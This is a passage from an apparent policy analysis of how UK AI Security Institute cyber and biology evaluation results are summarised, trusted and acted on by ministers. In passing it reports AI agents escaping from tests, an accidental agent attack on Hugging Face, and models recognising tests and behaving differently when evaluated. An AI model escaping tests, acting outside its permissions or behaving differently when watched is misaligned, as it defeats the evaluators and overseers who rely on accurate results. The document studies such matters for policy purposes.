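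Reputation can mislead policy writers. Several wrongly believed that the big medical databases exclude predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee. In an earlier study, Albert and his colleagues found more than 1,200 policy documents that cited a single predatory publisher. One interviewee thought that a bad source among 80 citations hardly mattered. That may be true of a long review, but a bad source matters much more in a ministerial letter that relies on one number.

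The study is small, and the researchers recruited more than half of the interviewees through their own contacts or a recommendation. Its findings may still apply to AI evaluations, which have fewer established checklists than medicine and seldom appear in a journal whose reputation readers can go by. A civil servant summarising a test on a tight deadline may therefore rely on AISI's name, as the health writers relied on the names of famous journals.

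### How 4.7 months became four

AISI's estimate of how fast AI hacking ability grows shows what can happen to a finding on its way to officials. AISI gives models a set of hacking tasks and records how long a human expert would need for each. The estimate concerns a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

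AISI wrote in its December 2025 Trends Report that the time horizon at a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months. It called this an upper bound, meaning the true doubling time could be shorter. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology wrote in its announcement that the duration of "some cyber tasks" that AI could complete was doubling every eight months, but left out the success rate and the upper bound.

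In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a new estimate of 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, explains that the estimate covered the period since late 2024 and required 80% reliability. The tasks were short and self-contained, and tested only some of the skills needed for a real attack. Models could process at most 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task, which made results comparable but understated what the models could do.

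On 15 April Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that, according to AISI, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months before. Their previous sentence was about cyber capabilities, so a careful reader could guess what they meant, but the claim would seem to cover everything AI can do if someone quoted it alone. The ministers also left out the kind of task, the success rate and the token limit, and did not explain why the figure was four.

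Rounding would turn 4.7 into five. Officials may have updated the estimate to include Mythos, which did much better than the trend predicted. They may also have looked at METR's figures for software tasks, which gave a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos and four with it. Either would be a reasonable basis for the ministers' number, but business leaders could not tell from the letter which one the ministers used, if either.

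The difference compounds over a year, because a time horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in 12 months. The table applies this to the British figures and to an estimate by the firm Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and slightly fewer tokens, so its figure is not exactly comparable.

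| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year, if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, late 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Ministers, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |

The growth is in the length of tasks models can complete, so a model that moves from 16-minute tasks to 32-minute ones has not become twice as dangerous.

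Most of the press coverage repeated the ministers' version. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, and techUK, a trade association, called this a finding of AISI's latest report. An adviser at Huntress, a security company, told IT Security Guru (2026) that the rate was "twice the pace recorded just months ago". AISI compared its own estimates in roughly the same way, but the chart behind the December figure begins in early 2023, before the period the February estimate covers. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the different starting points.

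When AISI published its own account in May, Help Net Security quoted the 4.7-month figure together with the 80% reliability and the token limit. AISI had put all three in one sentence, which made it hard to quote one without the others. One article is little evidence, but this way of writing is easy to copy.

Summaries don't always exaggerate. About a week after the ministers called Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than earlier models, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation. Ofcom described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses, though it also called this a clear escalation. A company that received both letters would have struggled to tell how big a step AISI had found.

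The changes probably did little harm in April, because the advice to companies would have been sensible whether the doubling time was four months or six. They would matter more if the Treasury used the four-month figure to plan a budget, or if another department took it to mean that AI was improving equally fast at teaching or medicine. The ministers could have avoided this risk with a sentence of about the same length: "In AISI's tests, the length of hacking task that models usually complete has doubled about every five months."

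### How to express uncertainty

A range helps officials only if they know what it measures. AISI reported that leaving out any one model would move the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows only that the trend does not depend on one model, but an official could easily mistake it for the full uncertainty. The estimate is also uncertain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and because AISI estimated many of the human times instead of measuring them. Mythos completed all six tasks every time, so AISI could not measure its limit with these tests.

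Odds ratios cause a different problem, because many readers will mistake them for ratios of success rates. In the Trends Report, AISI wrote that non-experts with access to AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol than those with only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with AI, which is 2.7 times as high. Giving both success rates would be clearer. Officials also tend to take too little notice of wide confidence intervals, so the testers should explain in words what the range means for the decision.

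Testers often have no success rate to report for a forecast, so they use words such as "likely". Different readers take these words to mean very different odds. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described an example from 1951, when American intelligence judged that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

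British intelligence analysts use a standard scale, the probability yardstick, to reduce this confusion:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

A scale works only if readers use it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public to interpret sentences from UN climate panel reports. The panel defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but many people chose much lower numbers, even when they could look up the definition. Their answers were closer to the panel's meaning when the sentence itself included the numbers. Budescu's team later found a similar pattern in 24 countries. Officials may do better than the public, but an AISI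 forecast could easily include the numbers too, as in "highly likely (80% to 90%)".

The yardstick suits forecasts better than test results. Mythos completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a 30% chance is "unlikely" on the yardstick. A minister who heard that the model was unlikely to succeed might stop worrying, even though the test had shown that it could. AISI should report the count and use the yardstick only for forecasts.

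### Findings, options and recommendations

AISI's Trends Report makes no policy recommendations. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published the same day, states that the results would "inform policy decisions". Its section on risks mostly lists work already under way, such as testing models and funding research. A minister who read both documents would have learned much about AI, but not which new decisions the results called for.

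The April letter combined a finding with advice for companies. For example, Kendall and Jarvis told them to get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic defences, and to join a free service that warns them of possible attacks. AISI supplied the finding, while the advice came from ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI says this is its usual arrangement, in which it measures progress and bodies such as the Centre publish the advice.

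The policy-brief trial offers some support for adding advice, since the opinion pieces affected what readers did without clearly changing their beliefs. Officials have also said in interviews that clear recommendations help them use research. But a minister who dislikes AISI's proposed remedy may become suspicious of a sound test result.

A list of options avoids some of that. If testers found that a model's safeguards were weak, a note could set out the benefits and drawbacks of asking the developer for a fix, warning hospitals, or doing nothing until a second test. The minister would still make the choice. Civil servants who know the drawbacks could write the note and keep it separate from the results, so that nobody confuses a policy judgement with a measurement.

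A list of options for a minister should include doing nothing, because that is what happens if nobody decides. The minister should also know who wrote the list, because the writer can steer the decision, for example by placing one sensible option between two absurd ones.

### Secrecy and reporting standards

AISI withheld the details of high-risk tasks from its Trends Report to prevent misuse. It also combined results from different models, which removes information an official may need. For example, the 40-fold improvement in safeguards came from comparing two unnamed models released six months apart. An official deciding which company's model a hospital should use learns from this that safeguards can differ greatly between models, but not which model to avoid.

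The government's announcement left out more. The department described the result as an improvement "between model generations". It omitted AISI's statements, which were not secret, that the result concerned attempts to obtain help with biological weapons, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and that progress was not universal.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can sometimes publish results once they are less sensitive. In its 2026 post on open-weight models, it disclosed that its earlier internal tests had found a wider gap, with those models 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. Publication let outsiders see the trend, but too late to question the earlier figure while officials were relying on it.

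Reporting standards can make gaps in a report easier to notice. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed one called STREAM for tests of chemical and biological risk described in AI developers' reports. Under STREAM, a report should state what danger a test is meant to measure, how the testers built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, how well people did on the same test, and what result would have changed the testers' conclusion. The standard is meant to let outsiders judge whether a report contains enough detail to support its claims.

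Most of these questions also apply to hacking tests. AISI answers several of them in its May post, including how it measured human times and why it limited tokens. The ministers' sentence about four-month doubling answers none of them. Nobody would expect a methods section in a letter to business, but the ministers could have linked to one.

A complete report can still describe a badly designed test, and a tester can fill in every section of a template without being candid. When details are secret, testers can at least say what kind of information they left out and who outside the team has seen it. Albert and colleagues found that health writers already do something similar for weak evidence; one explained its limits to policymakers in a footnote or box. Few ministers will read a reporting standard, but an adviser could use one in half an hour to find the missing condition and ask the testers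 about it before the minister signs the letter.

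## Why do findings that officials believe often lead to no action?

Officials often fail to act on a finding they believe because acting would mean starting something new. In one study of American cities, departments kept 67% of the tested changes to messages they already sent, but only 12% of those that needed a new message. In 2026, British ministers likewise responded to AI findings through existing schemes. By early December, they had still not introduced the law on frontier models that Labour promised in 2024, or set a timetable for it. Inertia is only part of the reason, since ministers also wanted investment and relied on companies' goodwill.

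### What 30 cities did with their own evidence

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a small change to a letter, email or similar message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. Officials should have found it easier to act on this evidence than on almost any other, because the changes were cheap, city staff helped to design them, and officials had dealt with any political objections before the trial began.

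Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked every department involved whether it had used the tested message since the trial. Departments had done so after 20 of the 73 trials (27%). The table compares the results with the average predictions of 118 researchers and practitioners (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

| Type of trial | Changes adopted | Share adopted | Experts' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
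| No effect or a negative one | 4 of 16 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive effect, but not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% | 47% |
| New message | 6 of 52 | 12% | 30% |
| Change to an existing message | 14 of 21 | 67% | 41% |

Half of the changes that cities kept had shown no clear benefit. The experts expected good results to matter much more than they did.

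Evidence may still affect adoption. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap in adoption between clearly successful trials and the rest runs from 15 points lower to 26 points higher for the successful ones. Adoption also rose from 17% among the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% among the third with the largest, though this could be chance too. The 55-point gap between new and existing messages is far too large to be due to chance.

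### Why the researchers blame inertia

Cost does not seem to be the main reason cities act on findings more often when they already send a letter than when they would have to create one. A city has already budgeted for a letter it sends every year but has to find money for a new one. If cost were the main reason, the gap should shrink for emails and other electronic messages, which cost almost nothing to send, but DellaVigna and colleagues found much the same gap for these messages.

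The gap also appeared between trials in the same city, which makes it less likely that the explanation is well-run departments both sending more messages and making better use of evidence. The departments had about as many online forms as their counterparts in similar nearby cities, and changed them about as often, which suggests that they were not unusual. This check is indirect, and the researchers could not measure everything that might differ between trials, such as what officials believed beforehand.

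They favour organisational inertia as the explanation. On this account, officials must decide whether to send a message and then what it should say. An existing letter already goes out routinely, so an official only has to change the wording. With a new letter, it may be nobody's job to send it again after the trial ends. This fits what the departments did, because when they didn't adopt a new message, they sent nothing afterwards rather than a different version.

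The researchers also surveyed city employees about 25 trials whose positive results the city had not used, and they surveyed 45 city policymakers who had taken no part in the trials. Both groups thought making adoption a priority for decision-makers would help more than money, training or practical support. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as least helpful. The answers match what the cities did, though staff may find it easier to blame their superiors than themselves.

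If the cities had adopted every effective change, the outcomes they wanted, such as people paying bills on time, would have improved by an average of 2.70 percentage points. Instead, they improved by about 0.89 points.

### Does the same pattern appear in AI policy?

In April 2026, after AISI tested Mythos, ministers mostly pointed companies to existing government schemes. In October the government responded to AI agents escaping from tests by adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. In June, American officials used existing export control powers to restrict two Anthropic models. In each case officials could act on a new finding through a scheme, bill or legal power that was already in place.

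The resemblance to the cities suggests inertia, but a letter to business is also cheaper and less controversial than a law on frontier models, so ministers would have found the letter easier even without inertia. DellaVigna and colleagues could separate inertia from cost because some of the messages were nearly free, but there is no comparison as clean in British AI policy.

Ministers can also take new measures quickly. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI the day after the date on AISI's letter. He didn't need the agreement of Parliament, the companies or Washington, so how many others have to agree may matter as much as whether a measure is new.

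### The missing law on frontier models

Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* recalls that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". *The upcoming King’s Speech*, a March 2026 opinion article in Computer Weekly, says people expected a draft bill at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, but neither appeared.

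Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report from June 2025, describes the UK government's original plan, a short bill that would have dealt with AISI's main weakness by making companies submit their models to it for testing. Ministers postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, intended to introduce a broader bill that also covered copyright. That probably made agreement harder, because AI companies were already fighting musicians and other artists over copyright.

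Lawyers at Lewis Silkin also suspected American influence. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, calls this the "Washington effect", in which other governments lower their ambitions because the United States is wary of new rules. Public opinion is less likely to be an obstacle. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes that Mediafax cites, 88% of respondents in Britain said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks.

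Burnham's government has left open the possibility of a law. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the Commons committee in a letter on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

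A week later the government tabled its new clause for the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the clause should help the government learn how AI security incidents happen, and that a consultation and more detailed rules will follow. Commentators disagree about how much power the clause would give ministers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says they could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish them if they refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

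Miller, of the security firm HelmGuard, reads the clause much more narrowly in *Cyber security*. By his account, it lets the government gather information after an incident in which someone has lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent, so it would not cover many near misses. The MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of a case it would cover, and the minister replied that he might need to answer by letter. Both readings are opinions, and the detailed rules may decide which is right. Under either reading, the bill is not the frontier AI law that Labour promised, because it is still mainly about the security of essential services.

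By 2 December the government had still not set a timetable for dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham told the Liaison Committee that countries should first agree on common principles. He said ministers could use the cyber bill to add some requirements, but that the bill didn't fully deal with AI's wider problems. Parliament's human rights committee had asked for a comprehensive law in September, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators.

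The argument for seeking international agreement first is reasonable, because most leading developers are abroad and a British ban would not stop them building a dangerous model elsewhere. But the G20 leaders won't meet in Manchester until November 2027, and the modest law that ministers postponed in 2025 did not need a treaty. Britain could require companies that sell models there to let AISI test them, though it might have to negotiate with Washington to make this work.

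Backbenchers can't easily make up for government inaction. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, with a second reading scheduled for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further without government support.

### Power, ownership and competing aims

Without a law, ministers can often only ask companies to cooperate. Narayan told developers in October that "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no general power to stop a company that ignored him.

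Even where the government has powers, ministers may be unsure who should use them. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that members of the House of Lords asked who would handle AI funding and strategy after Burnham broke up the technology department in July. By October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, Narayan was leading one programme jointly with the security minister and the culture department's cyber minister. The programme uses AI to find weaknesses in government systems.

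Infosecurity Magazine also reported that the culture department, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work together on how to contain AI agents that go wrong. Sharing the work brings in more expertise, but each minister can reasonably wait for another to act first.

In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was also struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to let an AI minister attend Cabinet, but said he was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

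The bill that ministers postponed in 2025 is the clearest example of growth competing with safety. A minister could believe everything AISI had found and still postpone the bill if she thought it would certainly eliminate jobs but might not prevent any harm. More test results would change her mind only if they changed her view of that trade-off.

Ministers also risk losing access to models if they regulate, because a developer that disliked a new British rule could stop cooperating with AISI. Narayan said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States able to examine almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. It is hard to show that fear of losing this access has blocked any particular measure, because ministers have little reason to admit it. Holding back does not guarantee access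 either, since AISI missed out on a new Anthropic model in September even though Parliament had passed no frontier AI law.

Some findings are too general to suggest a next step. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage of AISI's November letter that Burnham read to MPs. The passage warned that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. A minister can accept this warning without knowing whether to fund research, inspect laboratories or limit the computing power that companies use. Burnham responded with four principles, which he called the start of a conversation.

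By contrast, government teams used frontier AI in a series of internal hackathons to find more than 400 software flaws in public sector systems, and staff then fixed them. Each flaw had an obvious remedy and an organisation responsible for the software. An evaluation team can't make every warning that specific, because the largest risks may also be the least understood. But it can say which decision a warning is relevant to and what evidence would justify a stronger response.

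### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of when governments act, based largely on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that move fairly independently: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when the three come together in what he called a policy window. Windows often close quickly, so people who want change need a proposal ready before one opens.

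November 2026 looks like such a window. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered a cyberattack, after weeks of technology outages that delayed travellers and disrupted work. Byrne's committee had published its proposals less than two weeks before Burnham gave evidence, and Byrne told him that Burnham's four principles echoed many of them. Britain was also about to take over the G20 presidency, which gave a new prime minister an international audience and a deadline.

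A diplomatic plan and a review of cyber defences went ahead during the policy window, but the committee's proposed law did not. The politics explain this difference better than the problem does. Burnham could launch an international effort on his own authority, while a law would have required him to settle the disputes over growth and American cooperation first.

Parliament's timetable creates shorter opportunities to act. The government added its AI clause at what Smith calls the last substantive stage for amending the cyber bill. Miller writes that OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face is widely seen as the reason for the clause. If so, an incident in July led to a clause in October because a suitable bill happened to be before Parliament. A similar finding the following spring might have had to wait for another bill.

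Kingdon's theory explains past decisions better than it predicts new ones, because it is easy to conclude after a government has acted that a policy window was open. But evaluation teams know in advance when some events will happen, including budgets, summits and the stages of a bill. They can have the relevant results ready, along with a proposal that somebody else has already drafted.

### What a legal duty can and can't replace

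The European Union has imposed legal duties rather than relying on voluntary cooperation. Under its AI Act, which became law in 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code.

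If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access. The Act is aimed mainly at models on the EU market, but AISI often tests models before release, so voluntary cooperation can give the British government information earlier than the Commission would get it under the Act.

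| What officials need | Britain | European Union | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model to test | The developer agrees to supply it | The Commission can require access | That it is the version people really use |
| News of an incident | The developer usually chooses whether to report | Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | That the developer noticed what happened |
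| A sound result | AISI's testers | Commission staff or experts they appoint | That the testers are competent and honest |
| A response | Mostly advice and public pressure | Orders and fines | That officials will use their powers |

A legal duty can therefore make AISI much less dependent on companies' goodwill. It could also help with disclosure. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A regulator with the right powers could insist on reading the full version, even if the public could not.

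A law does little to replace trust in the testers, and may require more of it. AISI can publish a tentative result and let companies decide what to do, but a European Commission official who wants to fine a developer needs evidence that will survive an appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. The company's lawyers will question how the testers ran every attempt, so officials may hold back a finding that they believe but could not defend in court.

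Inertia could also affect enforcement. If the city study's findings apply here, the Commission is more likely to act on a bad result when it tests models routinely than when someone has to start a special investigation. By early December it had had its powers for only four months, which is too short to judge them.

### How much evidence should come before regulation?

Some researchers argue that governments should use regulation to obtain evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a very high standard of proof can make governments neglect real risks. AI companies control much of the evidence, and some harms are far easier to measure than others. If officials wait for strong proof, the risks nobody can study will look smaller than they are. The researchers compare this with earlier disputes over tobacco and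 fossil fuels, in which companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 goals for "evidence-seeking" policy, including model registration, independent assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Such rules would mostly make companies reveal information, so a government could adopt them before it knew how dangerous the models were.

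*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, puts more emphasis on getting the evidence right. It calls for policy shaped by scientific understanding rather than hype. It also argues that policy should help produce evidence faster, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring more openness from companies and protecting outside researchers who look for faults.

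The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, because both support rules that would produce better information. The harder dispute is about what governments should do while the information is still poor, and the answer depends partly on who has the burden of proof. AISI's directors wrote in November that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. That lack of evidence is a reason to stop developers if they must show that a model is safe, but only a reason to do more research if the government must show that it is dangerous.

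The argument for restraint is that acting too early can do harm. Smith points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and that defenders need them as much as attackers do. Researchers had just used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that by one estimate is used on 70% of websites. A rule that delayed British access to such tools could leave those sites exposed for longer. She also objects that the government introduced broad powers so late in the cyber bill's passage that Parliament had little chance to examine them.

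Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures support her concern about access, but they don't show that AI laws caused the delays. Britain had no frontier AI law, yet its rate was nearly two-thirds of the EU's. The EU's stricter rules might explain at most the four-point difference, and companies may have had other reasons to launch there later.

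How much harm a mistake does also depends on the rule. If Britain required developers to report incidents and the danger turned out to be small, companies would have wasted some staff time, and Parliament could repeal the requirement. A mistaken ban on a model could deprive hospitals and security teams of a useful tool, and a late one might fail to prevent an attack. Ministers therefore need much less evidence to demand information than to block a release, and the bill they postponed in 2025 was mainly about getting information.

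## How much trust do evaluation findings deserve?

Officials can usually trust a finding that a model succeeded at a task more than one that it failed. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, unless it cheated. A failure may only mean that the testers gave the model too little computing time or a poor prompt, or didn't have access to the newest version. In either case, officials have to judge what would happen outside the test, which recent tests have both overstated and understated.

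### Trust in the trustworthy

In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to everyone else. She calls more trust "a stupid aim" and points out that the people who gave their savings to the American fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. People who want governments to act on AI evaluations often have this aim when they ask how to make officials trust the testers more.

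Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applies this to people who check others' work. An audit is useful if it gives people good reasons to trust an organisation or to stop trusting it, but it is worse than no audit if it makes them trust an untrustworthy one.

A survey showing that ministers trusted AISI more than they did a year ago would be good news only if they had also become better at telling its well-supported claims from its weaker ones. For example, an official could reasonably trust AISI's own count of Mythos's successful attacks more than the forecast in its November letter, which relied largely on companies' figures.

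### False alarms and false reassurance

The American export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 may have been a response to a false alarm. Anthropic said the jailbreak that prompted them was minor. If it was right, its customers lost the models for little gain in security, and officials may be slower to believe the next warning.

The opposite mistake is false reassurance, which one of AISI's results could easily have given an electricity company. In April, AISI reported that Mythos could not complete "Cooling Tower", the simulated industrial attack, but a newer version completed it in tests published in May. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had given that newer version to selected partners on 7 April, before AISI published the failure.

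AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warned that the test revealed little about the model's skill with industrial controls, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, the fullest international review of the subject, though AISI staff helped run its secretariat.

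How sure officials need to be depends on what they plan to do. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the warning is true, it is worth taking when the probability that the warning is true is higher than *C*/*L*. For a loss of £50 million, a £1 million campaign to get hospitals to update their software is worthwhile if that probability is above 2%, while a ban that costs £20 million is worthwhile only if it is above 40%. Officials rarely have such neat figures, but a finding can easily be strong enough to justify a warning letter without justifying a ban.

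### What success and failure can show

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do means little without a description of how the testers used it. Testers choose the model's instructions, software tools and computing power, and a different choice can turn a failure into a success.

In April, AISI concluded that Mythos could "at least" attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. In testing, Mythos finished a 32-step attack in only three of ten attempts, but it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. These results support the claims that Mythos was ahead of other models and could finish the attack, but they don't support a claim about how it would do against a bank with a security team watching its network.

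When a model fails a test, the result is harder to interpret. Testers may do too little "elicitation", the work of drawing out a model's full ability. They may also have to test a model that refuses dangerous requests, even though a criminal could later get round those refusals. Models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Computing time is the best-measured of these problems. Testers limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that each doubling of the limit raised success rates on cyber tasks by about the same amount. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also from AISI, reports the same pattern on simulated networks, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

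The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The Decoder reported that in a later AISI study, the length of task that models could complete doubled every 40 to 50 days with a limit of 50 million tokens, but every 67 to 91 days with a smaller limit. Even so, newer models did worse than older ones on about 10% to 30% of tasks.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every result as a lower bound on what a model can do and leaving a safety margin. This is sensible, but if officials take it too far, a model's failure on a test could never reassure them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, offers a more practical standard, that testers should try about as hard as a motivated criminal would. It notes that nobody knows exactly how much effort that is, because testers can always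 find another way to improve a model's score.

A model's failure in testing can be useful evidence. If skilled testers spend a month and a large computing budget on a model with no safeguards, and it can't get past the first step, a small criminal gang probably won't do better with the same model next week. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, so officials should set an early expiry date for any reassurance.

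### A laboratory trial with novices

A trial in Massachusetts shows how far test scores can differ from what people achieve with AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Models had already beaten experts on written tests of such work.

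The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory. Nobody taught them the procedures, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

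The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. An official who judged the danger from written tests alone would probably have overestimated how much these models helped.

But the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that the success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. An official who read "no significant difference" as "no difference" would be falsely reassured.

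The results for individual tasks were a little better for AI. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded in growing the cells, compared with 55% of the group without it, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this combined analysis only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

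Participants' experiences help explain the gap between the models' scores on written tests and the laboratory results. Models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Forty per cent of participants with access to AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

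Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Newer models are better, and people are learning to use them. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would first have to build. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices serious help. The trial suggests that the help was modest on average, but it doesn't show that adding the safeguards was a mistake.

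### Simulated networks and real ones

AISI's cyber tests have a similar gap, because the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also noted in its April report that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, which could get a real intruder thrown off the network.

Evidence from outside the tests supports part of the alarm about Mythos. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about 15 sets of cyber tests and found that Mythos was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measured how well a model exploits known software weaknesses.

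It is less clear whether Mythos was also much better at finding unknown weaknesses. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use to look for flaws, so extra searching could explain much of the increase. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

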